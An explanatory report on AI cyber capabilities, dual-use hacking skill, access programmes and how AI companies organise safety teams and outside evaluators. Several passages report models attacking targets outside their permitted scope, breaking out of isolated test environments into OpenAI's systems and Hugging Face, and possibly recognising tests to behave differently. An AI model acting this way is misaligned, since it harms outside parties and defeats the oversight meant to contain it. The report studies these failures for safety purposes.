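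Even two tests of roughly the same behaviour can rank models differently. OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking problems and planted an easier target that they weren't supposed to touch. Sol mounted a substantial attack on that target in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none, the reverse of AISI's ranking. OpenAI's training penalises cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks, and Astra may have learned to recognise temptations like this one without learning to respect limits everywhere. OpenAI cautioned that Astra's result was limited evidence of how it would behave in other settings.

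Sol's results vary just as much. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports another AISI evaluation, in which Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. Sol's rate of misbehaviour was 0.1%, 6%, 13% or 55%, depending on the test. A rate is useful for comparing models that took the same test under the same conditions, but it isn't a fixed property of a model.

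A stricter approach is to call a new model safer only if it does at least as well on every important measure. By that standard, Astra is neither safer nor less safe than Sol. This gives the company more specific problems to solve, though it may not settle whether to release the model. The company could keep Astra's better behaviour in ordinary work, state the limits of each task more clearly, and restore monitorability before training a stronger model.

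In results AISI published in December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra solved the Zero Energy exercise in every completed run, in a median time of 15.4 hours and at a cost of $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes a British official's warning that this doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. The exercise measured how well the models could attack a target they had permission to attack, so it doesn't show whether GPT-6.2 Astra is more likely than its predecessor to attack other targets. To find that out, AISI would have to put both models through the supply-chain test with the same instructions and the same safeguards switched off.

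## What happens when the dangerous skill is also the defence?

Hacking skill is dual use, so a company can't easily teach an AI model to defend computers without also teaching it to attack them. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) acknowledges that attack and defence "often rely on the same underlying knowledge and techniques".

### Finding, proving and repairing a flaw

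In August 2026, OpenAI described a flaw that GPT-5.6-Cyber had helped it find in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the programs in web pages. V8 wrongly left out a safety check when it converted certain values to whole numbers. A program could then get a much larger number than V8 expected and use it to access memory that should have been off limits.

A researcher has to notice the missing check to find this flaw, then work out what an attacker could do with the oversized number to prove that it is serious. The same analysis points to the repair, which is to add the missing check. Google has fixed the flaw.

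Defenders could in principle skip the proof, because they can repair a flaw without ever attacking it. But large programs contain far more suspected flaws than anyone has time to examine, and a working exploit shows which ones matter. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes a search of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system used in Android phones and much of cloud computing. OpenAI ran the search in October 2026 with the model it later released as GPT-6 Cyber. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) gives the stages:

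1. AI agents picked out the parts of the kernel that matter for security and that an ordinary user can reach. This left about 7% of the code.
2. Other agents searched that code and reported 2,308 possible bugs within 12 hours.
3. A third group tried to trigger each bug on an isolated machine, and succeeded with 1,724 of them in 30 hours.
4. Agents then attacked the most promising bugs. They built 1,169 exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the computer. Many exploited the same flaw, so OpenAI counted 948 distinct flaws.
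5. The system wrote a patch for each flaw, and human researchers review the exploits and patches before sending anything to the kernel's maintainers.

Without the fourth stage, the maintainers would have faced 1,724 real bugs with little idea which to fix first. Proof can also change the priority of a known bug. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber showed 30 known Firefox issues to be more severe than anyone had reported.

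An exploit has to use the flaw it is meant to prove, though. In an early run, agents claimed 200 successful exploits, but human reviewers found that 20 of them used an unknown flaw instead of the one the agent was assigned. A maintainer who patched only the assigned flaw would have left those attacks working. OpenAI tightened the rules and added an independent check.

Repair also takes some skill that an attacker doesn't need. A good patch has to close every variant of the flaw without breaking anything else, while an attacker needs only one way in and may not care what breaks. Teaching a model to attack therefore gives it much, but not all, of the skill it needs to defend.

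### Where attackers and defenders differ

A partly repaired program can still be easy to attack, because an attacker needs only one way in. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and an attacker has a 10% chance of finding each one. If the defender repairs 80, the attacker still has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of finding at least one of the other 20. The chance falls to 41% after 95 repairs and 10% after 99. This example is too pessimistic in one respect, because some flaws are easier to find than others, and defenders will probably repair the ones an attacker would have found first.

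Timing matters because a published patch also helps attackers, who can find the flaw by comparing the old and new versions of the program. Cybernews' *OpenAI’s agent uncovers 1K Linux kernel flaws, saving millions of dollars* quotes OpenAI's expectation that "even less capable models may be able to develop exploits once disclosed." So an attacker may not need a frontier model to exploit systems whose owners are slow to install recent patches.

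Suppose that every 10 days, half of the machines still unpatched install a patch. If attackers need 30 days to turn the patch into an exploit, 12.5% of machines are still exposed when they finish. If AI cuts this to one day and patching is no faster, 93% are still exposed.

Software repairs can take a long time to reach users after they are written. The Stack's *Linux bug “Copy Fail”* describes a serious kernel flaw that came to light after a language model had worked on the kernel for about an hour. Commenters on Hacker News, a technology forum, disagreed about whether it was too early to publish the details. One pointed out that patches had appeared a month before. Another replied that most users still couldn't get them through their Linux distribution, the packaged version of Linux that people install. The remarks are anonymous, but the delay is plausible because each distribution has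 to test and ship a kernel patch before its users can install it.

Access mostly favours defenders. They can read their own private code, test their systems openly and redesign a weak network, while an attacker usually starts outside and has to avoid notice. AISI accidentally made the attack easier when it tested GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy, its simulated company network. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error started the models further inside the network than AISI intended, though without login details. The results still show what Astra can do once inside, but they are weaker evidence that it could have reached that position on its own. AISI plans to test both starting positions.

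### What GPT-6 Cyber adds

GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit a specified flaw, compared with 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber, Help Net Security reported. Researchers from four universities and institutes built the test from 898 real flaws. The best model in their own tests was Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which exploited 157 of the flaws, or 17% (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*). OpenAI has since built its own version of the test, so the 17% and the 48.5% may not be comparable.

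The general model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 42.4%, according to The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*. It scored 10 points higher than the previous specialist model and only 6 points lower than the new one. If most of the skill comes from general progress, a company can't contain it by declining to train models that specialise in hacking. Any developer whose general models become good enough at programming will probably have much of the same ability.

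The Linux results show a larger jump. GPT-6 Cyber built exploits for 948 kernel flaws, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol using the same supporting software. TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* puts the figure for the older GPT-5.5-Cyber at 24. Defenders who rely on last year's model may repair every flaw it finds and still leave hundreds that an attacker with a better model could exploit.

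According to Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?*, even GPT-6 Cyber found only 40.3% of the flaws in tests where it couldn't see a program's source code. A company that scans a bought product without its source code and finds nothing shouldn't conclude that the product is secure.

The Linux search cost $1.2 million in computing fees, or about $1,280 per flaw. Hacking competitions have paid $20,000 to $70,000 for similar exploits. An attacker with the same model would benefit from the low price at least as much as a defender, because the attacker can stop after the first useful exploit, while the defender has to keep searching and pay people to check the results.

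OpenAI rated the model Critical. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways for a model to qualify for that rating. The model can find unknown flaws and build working exploits for them, at every level of severity and without human help, in many well-protected critical systems. Or it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

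### Who gets to use the model?

If the same model helps attackers and defenders, a developer can try to favour defenders by giving it to them first. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. AlternativeTo's *OpenAI introduces GPT-5.4-Cyber, its response to Anthropic’s Mythos for cybersecurity* describes Mythos as limited to a small group of major companies, while OpenAI offered its model more widely to defenders whose identity it had verified. Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for vetted users, gives them abilities that its public models might block.

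The head start was short. Within about a month, Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was nearly as good at hacking as Mythos. AISI had tested both models on a simulated 32-step corporate attack that no model had completed before Mythos. Mythos completed it in 3 of 10 runs and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10, too small a difference to show that either was better. Still, an equally good model from a rival company doesn't end the defenders' lead if its safeguards keep attackers from using it to hack.

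OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has two levels. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders the general models without the external filters that screen requests about hacking. It covers work such as reviewing code, analysing malicious software and checking patches. Daybreak Red gives access to the specialist cyber models for building exploits and testing systems. To measure the difference, OpenAI counted how often models would carry out advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or linking several exploits into one attack:

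| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Daybreak Blue barely affects these requests because OpenAI removes only the filters around the model, and the model itself still refuses, so access to Daybreak Red matters a lot. OpenAI checks identities, monitors use, makes customers sign legal statements and requires hardware security keys for individual accounts. The Indian Express reports that GPT-6 Cyber went first to selected Red customers, with the rest to follow over several weeks. On the same day, OpenAI opened GPT-5.6-Cyber to all Red customers.

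Some security researchers object that these limits leave them behind the attackers they defend against. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports their complaint that attackers can use open-weight models, which anyone can download, with the safeguards removed. Willison also argues that unequal access to models is making it harder for people to secure software.

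The completion rates support the objection for defenders who have only Daybreak Blue. An attacker's modified open model is weaker but follows instructions, while Daybreak Blue refuses 98% of the most advanced requests. These refusals put defenders at a disadvantage when they need an exploit to persuade a manager or supplier that a flaw is serious.

But wider release would also give attackers the stronger model, and not every defender needs it. One good patch from Mozilla protects everyone who installs the next version of Firefox. Giving the best model to the maintainers of widely used software should therefore provide much of the benefit. OpenAI says it is also using computing power to find and patch flaws in open-source software for free.

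This leaves out organisations that write their own software or connect standard products in unusual ways, because nobody else will find the flaws in their systems. A hospital or a small water company may have many such systems and no specialist security staff. OpenAI has announced a $1 billion programme to subsidise access for government agencies and essential services with limited resources. The subsidy will help, but an organisation with nobody to act on what a model finds needs staff first.

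### How many flaws have people repaired?

A Linux flaw stays open until maintainers fix it, so finding 948 of them did not by itself produce the "thousand fewer paths to root" that OpenAI's title refers to (root is full control of a Linux computer). When OpenAI finished its search and manual analysis after 10 days, maintainers had patched 61 of the flaws, or 6%, in the main kernel. Another 43 had patches waiting in staging, and people were publicly reporting or discussing 299.

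Even the 61 repairs may not be OpenAI's achievement. TechRadar describes them as flaws that maintainers had already patched by the time OpenAI completed its analysis, so somebody else may have reported them first. Of the 948 flaws, 588 were previously unknown, so other people had already found the remaining 360. This overlap makes the search's discoveries less impressive, but it makes repair more urgent, because some attackers can probably find the flaws that several defenders can find.

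By the release of GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI had sent maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches. The Linux community had suggested sending the most serious findings first. This was sensible, because sending everything at once would only have moved the queue from OpenAI to the maintainers. If maintainers could properly review 50 patches a week, for example, 948 patches would take them 19 weeks.

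Some press reports were much more optimistic. The Vanguard USA, citing another outlet, reported that the software's owners had patched all the flaws. That is hard to believe for Linux, which would have needed nearly 900 repairs in a couple of weeks.

Repairs to Firefox went much better than repairs to Linux, though reports differ on how many flaws Mozilla has fixed. *OpenAI meldet 948 Wege zu Root-Rechten unter Linux*, on the German technology site Hardwareluxx, reports that Mozilla has corrected more than 60 of the 81 new high-severity flaws. ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel* says that Mozilla has patched all of them. Mozilla had fewer flaws to fix, controls its own code and sends updates straight to users. The Linux and Firefox counts may also cover different lengths of time, so they don't show that Mozilla works ten times faster.

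The waiting period is also a hazard, because OpenAI now has working exploits for hundreds of unpatched flaws. It has withheld the technical details, but anyone who stole the collection could use it to take over Linux machines to which they already had limited access. Building an exploit before the patch is ready therefore makes sense only if the developer can store it safely or if the exploit gets the patch written sooner.

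It is uncertain whether defenders are catching up overall. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, wrote on 8 November that fixes were "coming in faster than the new reports, and that sounds lovely if true". But according to figures from Google's threat intelligence group, the number of flaws disclosed each month more than doubled during 2026, and the number that attackers exploited rose similarly. More disclosures could mean that defenders are finding flaws that would otherwise have stayed dangerous, but the rise in exploitation is harder to reconcile with defenders catching up.

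GPT-6 Cyber found 81 more high-severity flaws in Firefox after several generations of frontier models had already helped to strengthen it. Defenders can hope that a program eventually runs out of serious flaws, leaving even a very strong attacker with nothing to find, but this result suggests that point is still some way off. Each stronger model gives defenders new flaws to fix, and they have to finish before attackers get a model that can find the same ones.

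### The Hugging Face incident

Measuring this skill can also cause harm. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model could carry out difficult attacks. To find the most they could do, it turned off the filters that normally stop models from pursuing high-risk hacking. The models were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but they attacked OpenAI's own research systems and broke into Hugging Face, which had no part in the test. OpenAI calls the attack an unintended by-product of the models' attempts to solve the evaluation.

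OpenAI had a good reason to turn the filters off, because safeguards can hide how dangerous a model is, as they did in the Llama-3 family. But the filters were off while OpenAI was asking the models to be as dangerous as they could, and the same technical report concludes that the guardrails OpenAI uses in its products would have flagged the incident as unsafe.

Two events had also given some warning. The report dates the first unexpected communication between agents to May, and in early July agents compromised an internal system and caused an outage. Neither event had hurt an outsider, so they may have looked like ordinary technical trouble.

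Like gain-of-function research, the test needed a dangerous subject. The biologists who met at Asilomar could use weakened bacteria because they wanted to study the DNA inside them, not how well the bacteria survived. OpenAI couldn't weaken its models because it wanted to measure their strength. Nearly all the protection had to come from the environment around the models, and a model that is good at hacking is good at breaking out of such environments.

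A developer can still reduce the risk by letting a model attack the test target while monitoring for anything it aims elsewhere. By August, OpenAI was monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and evaluation, and had a security response to interrupt risky activity. It also paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. If such monitoring had been in place and had worked in July, OpenAI could have measured the same skill with less danger to other companies.

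The incident also led to a new evaluation, ExploitGym Honeypot, in which a model working on a task has the chance to exploit a service outside its permitted scope. GPT-6 Cyber avoided exploiting that service in 99.93% of tests, compared with 94.49% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. With the safety instructions that OpenAI adds in deployment, GPT-6 Cyber avoided exploiting it in every test.

This is a large improvement on the failure OpenAI had in mind, but it is less clear how far it extends to other failures. The Vanguard USA reports that training for GPT-6 Cyber included a simulated evaluation modelled on the incident, so the model, like Astra, may have learned mainly to recognise this kind of temptation. The Insider adds that OpenAI still worries about models recognising a test and changing their behaviour, so it tries to make its tests more realistic.

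OpenAI has also used the dangerous skill to improve its own containment. In controlled tests, agents running GPT-6 Cyber and other models broke out of isolated environments, and the company used what it learned to patch software and tighten network restrictions. This is the best argument for building such a model, since someone with the same skill will eventually try those defences. But it works only if the test environment is itself secure, and the July incident showed that a developer can fail to secure it.

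### Why biology is harder to defend

OpenAI strengthened its biological safeguards in June 2025, when its models were approaching the High level in that field, and says it is applying the same principle to cybersecurity. A dangerous skill helps the defence more in cybersecurity than in biology. An exploit often leads a programmer to the faulty code, which the programmer can change. Knowing how to make a virus more dangerous may tell doctors what to watch for, but it doesn't give them a vaccine, and nobody can change the human body to remove the weakness.

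Countermeasures are also slower. Scientists published the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, and Moderna settled on a vaccine design within days. Britain authorised the first vaccine to complete large trials, from Pfizer and BioNTech, that December. Most of the time in between went on testing, manufacturing and approval. A better AI model could have saved at most a few days of design, unless it had also helped shorten those steps.

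Software patches can have delays of this kind too. Dragos, a security firm specialising in industrial equipment, gave a frontier model access to a mock power plant, where it found two previously unknown flaws in software for managing safety equipment. The operator of a real plant may have to wait for a planned shutdown to install a patch. But once a patch exists, copying it costs almost nothing, whereas every person needs their own dose of a vaccine, and some will refuse it.

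This makes a release like Daybreak's much less attractive in biology. Giving vetted researchers a model that excels at designing pathogens would create a danger at once, in return for protection that might arrive a year later or not at all. The case for withholding the skill is stronger, as the Arc Institute tried to do by leaving human viruses out of Evo 2's training data. Defenders can meanwhile work on measures that don't depend on knowing the exact pathogen, such as air filtration, protective masks and vaccines against whole families of viruses. Mythos gave software defenders a head start of roughly a month, which is long enough to update a browser, but a COVID-19 vaccine took more than ten times as long to arrive, so defenders in biology would have to start well before the dangerous model exists.

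## How do AI companies organise their safety and capability teams?

AI companies organise safety work in five main ways, and a large developer may use several at once. The arrangements differ in whom the safety staff report to, how much computing power they get, and whether they can study unreleased models. They also differ in who holds launch authority, which is the power to delay or stop the training or release of a model. The usual pattern is roughly this:

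| Arrangement | Reports to | Computing power | Unreleased models | Launch authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate safety research team | Head of research or chief executive | Its own allocation | Usually | None |
| Central risk assessment team | Head of safety | Enough to run tests | Yes, before release | Recommends |
| Safety staff inside model teams | Whoever leads the model | A share of the model's budget | Yes, throughout training | None of their own |
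| Named officer or council | Chief executive or board | Little or none | Mostly through other people's reports | Yes, at least on paper |
| Outside evaluators in the company | Their own organisation | Whatever the company grants | Whatever the company grants | None, but they may publish |

OpenAI has tried versions of all five since 2023.

### A separate safety research team

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023 and gave it four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, then the chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike. Other staff handled problems with existing products, and by December 2023 OpenAI had a separate Safety Systems team to prevent misuse of the models it already had.

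The chief scientist was one of Superalignment's leaders, which gave the team direct access to the company's top management. The team had no authority over launches, but it hardly needed any because it was studying systems that didn't exist yet. It did need computing power to train and test models in experiments that earned the company no money.

The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* describes OpenAI's pledge to the team as 20% of the company's computing power. The original pledge was narrower, covering 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, to be used over four years. If a company triples its computing power in a year, 20% of the old total is about 7% of the new one. OpenAI also set no yearly schedule, so it could give the team very little at first without strictly breaking its promise.

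Fortune reported in May 2024, citing unnamed people familiar with the team, that Superalignment never received the 20% of computing power it was promised and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests for more. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published how much the team used, so outsiders can't check this. But Leike, who co-led the team, wrote when he resigned that month that it had sometimes struggled for computing power.

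OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team after both leaders left, less than a year after announcing the team. *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* (Morris, 2024) reported that the remaining members joined the company's broader research efforts. The AGI Readiness team ended in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. In February 2026, OpenAI disbanded a third team, Mission Alignment, after 16 months and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist".

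The Next Web calls Mission Alignment the successor to Superalignment. That seems generous, since Mission Alignment worked mainly on explaining and promoting OpenAI's mission to staff and the public, while Superalignment was a research group with a claim on a fifth of the company's computing power.

All three teams ended when their leaders left or changed jobs. Perhaps a separate team rarely outlasts the person whose standing protects it. Leike's complaint suggests that leaders can also leave because the company has stopped supporting their team.

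### A central risk assessment team

A central risk assessment team tests new models for dangerous capabilities and judges whether the safeguards are good enough. At OpenAI, the Preparedness team did this under the company's Preparedness Framework. Testing a model generally takes much less computing power than training it, but the team needs access to the model before release.

Preparedness could recommend a delay but couldn't order one. Under the 2025 version of the rulebook, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leaders decide, and the board can reverse their decision. A 2024 forum post, *GPT-4o system card*, says OpenAI had recently removed Preparedness's leader and placed the team under Safety Systems, which the post describes as too focused on the short term.

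In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), which relayed the report, senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with different people responsible for biological risk and cybersecurity. Nobody appeared to have lost a job. The team's head, Dylan Scandinaro, whom OpenAI had hired from Anthropic in February, moved to work on AI that improves itself. Dent (2026) also relayed the report in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*.

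OpenAI denied the Financial Times report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web on 18 August. The spokesperson said OpenAI had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical capabilities, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

In both accounts, specialists in each subject now run the assessments, but the accounts differ on whether those specialists still form a team. The difference matters because some risks span more than one subject. For example, a model that is good at hacking might break into the computers that control its own training, which would concern both the cybersecurity leader and the self-improvement leader. By OpenAI's account, Jain would have to combine their findings. She also runs the rest of safety systems, and the spokesperson's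 statement didn't name a new head of Preparedness.

### Safety staff inside model teams

Safety researchers who work inside a model team get the earliest access to a new model. They can examine checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model partway through training, and suggest changes while training continues. They don't have to ask another department for computing power, but their experiments compete with the work of finishing the model. Even a test that uses 100 of a team's 1,000 chips for three days, about 1% of its monthly computing time, may need approval from the manager who promised the release date.

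OpenAI moved towards this arrangement in July 2026, when Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, put the safety teams under Mia Glaese and gave her the new title of vice president of research and safety. Jain took over from Heidecke, at first as interim head. Chen's stated reason, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, was to give safety work "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

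The July change merged the reporting lines, which is different from moving safety staff into the teams that train models. Safety Systems still had its own head, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have published how many safety staff work inside model teams or what share of the computing power they use. If the Financial Times was right about Preparedness, OpenAI went further with its risk assessors a few weeks later.

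Safety staff can influence a launch under this structure. In September 2026, OpenAI held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* that the company's researchers had raised security concerns, and quoted Jain as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour. It isn't clear who made the decision, or whether Jain could have stopped the release if Glaese or the chief executive, Sam Altman, had wanted to go ahead.

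### A named officer or council

In late May 2024, days after dissolving its Superalignment team, OpenAI announced a Safety and Security Committee. Morris lists its members as Altman, the chief executive, and three other directors, Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman. The committee had 90 days to review the company's safeguards and make recommendations to the full board, so Altman was helping to oversee his own decisions. That September, he left the committee and Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University became its chair. OpenAI also announced that the committee could delay a release until safety concerns were resolved.

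The committee has more formal authority over launches than anyone else concerned with safety at OpenAI. But its members are directors who don't train or test models themselves, so they can act only on dangers that staff or outsiders report to them. Their power therefore depends on how well the other arrangements work.

Under Anthropic's October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy, the responsible scaling officer and the chief executive together decide whether a model has reached a danger threshold and whether its safeguards are sufficient. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, became responsible scaling officer that month. He therefore had easy access to unreleased models and understood them well, but he also helped to lead the research that the policy was supposed to restrain. Later versions of the policy may divide these duties differently.

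In August 2026, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. The shift was large, but it is weak evidence of how the company staffs alignment research, which needs different skills. Anthropic doesn't appear to publish how it divides computing power between safety and capability.

In 2025, Google DeepMind described an AGI Safety Council, led by its co-founder Shane Legg, that recommends safety measures, and a Responsibility and Safety Council that reviews projects. Under its Frontier Safety Framework from the same year, a governance body has to approve a safety case before the general release of any model that reaches a danger threshold. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. The company hasn't made clear how often a council has refused approval, or how much computing power its safety researchers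 receive.

Less is public about the other three companies. Meta promised in its 2025 Frontier AI Framework to stop developing a model if it could not reduce a critical risk, but it has not publicly identified a safety officer who could order the stop on their own. xAI planned in its 2025 framework to make particular employees responsible for particular risks. It did not clearly say whether those employees could overrule the people building its models.

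Safe Superintelligence, Sutskever's company, appears not to have published a safety framework or a description of its teams. Its founders promised to work on safety and capabilities together, which suggests they wouldn't want separate departments, but they didn't name anyone who could halt the capability work.

### Outside evaluators placed in the company

OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*. These tests often came shortly before release, when the model was nearly finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may also come from a company using a model internally before release. Other risks depend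 on the company's practices, such as whether its monitoring covers every use, and nobody can discover those practices by questioning the finished model.

Companies began sharing more in early 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and told METR how they monitored those models. METR could disclose only the non-public information that the developers approved.

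METR's later investigation of the Hugging Face incident suffered from a shortage of time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that three researchers, two of them from METR, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.)

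In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing evaluators inside AI companies permanently and committed Anthropic to doing so. Under the pledge, quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), the evaluators would have "ongoing, employee-like access", check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. Sam Altman pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

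Later that month, OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors. One condition was that the company have time to fix problems before anyone published them, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI then signed a White House agreement on independent evaluations, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The agreement is voluntary and does not commit companies to giving evaluators employee-like access.

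Anthropic announced in October that METR, an outside evaluator, had begun work. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They don't have access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what was removed.

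Anthropic is developing three levels of access for evaluators, and only METR has the highest. Evaluators at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need permission to publish.

OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their tasks and publication rights differ from one another and from the arrangements at Anthropic:

| Evaluator | Company | Task | Publication |
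|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Without approval, subject to narrow redactions |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | The chemical and biological chapter of a risk report | Only with approval |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developer | Two reports, subject to redactions |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the monitoring of models | After OpenAI redacts confidential information |
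| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Results for released models only |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Some findings, though mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's list of what evaluators can access, which includes checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs. Apollo Research will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

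It still falls short of what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access to a handful of models and says this is not comparable to an employee's access. OpenAI also acknowledged, in a footnote quoted by Mother Jones, that METR's assessment would be less extensive than METR had proposed in October.

Conversations with staff are particularly restricted. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on Apollo's approved list approaches its team, Apollo has to bring in OpenAI before they can talk in depth. OpenAI replied that assessors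 can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

Apollo also can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week. If OpenAI declines to confirm this and Apollo can't find the records, Apollo may report that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. Readers would then know that some information was missing, but might not know that it concerned the monitor.

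Transluce can examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish the results. One of the models that broke into Hugging Face was an internal prototype, so a public report on an internal model could be especially useful. Transluce will still publish which access requests OpenAI refused, and it expects to carry out a broader assessment in early 2027.

In October, OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Balesni also wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If he is right, outside evaluators may learn little from staff even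 when they have permission to interview them.

David Robinson, who had overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier launches, left OpenAI that same month. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* reports his criticism that the company relied on trial and error. Departures like his also make an evaluator's work harder, because new arrivals depend on experienced staff to explain how the company made earlier launch decisions.

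Funding for these arrangements also varies. METR doesn't accept payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though companies provide access and free use of their models. Transluce isn't taking payment for its pilot either. By contrast, Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, the consulting firm it named as its first embedded evaluator, and that the two already run a joint business group. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence as a requirement and explains that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. Accenture could meet that condition and still have a lot to lose by offending Anthropic, its business partner.

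None of the evaluators has authority over launches. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but Gyges objects that Anthropic can withdraw whatever power it gives METR, whereas a bank can't withdraw its regulator's power. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also warns that the evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on development decisions.

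Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, and can take disputes about access or redactions directly to the committee. This is its one route to a body that could delay a release because of those findings, if the committee still has the power it received in 2024.

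## Should safety staff report to the people who build the models?

People who argue about where safety staff belong often treat three jobs as one: inventing safety methods, judging whether a model is safe enough, and deciding whether to release it. Suppose a new model sometimes claims to have finished work it hasn't done. A researcher invents a way to train it to report honestly. An assessor tests the retrained model and judges whether it meets the company's standard. An executive then decides whether to release it, weighing that judgement against the benefits to customers and the downsides of a delay.

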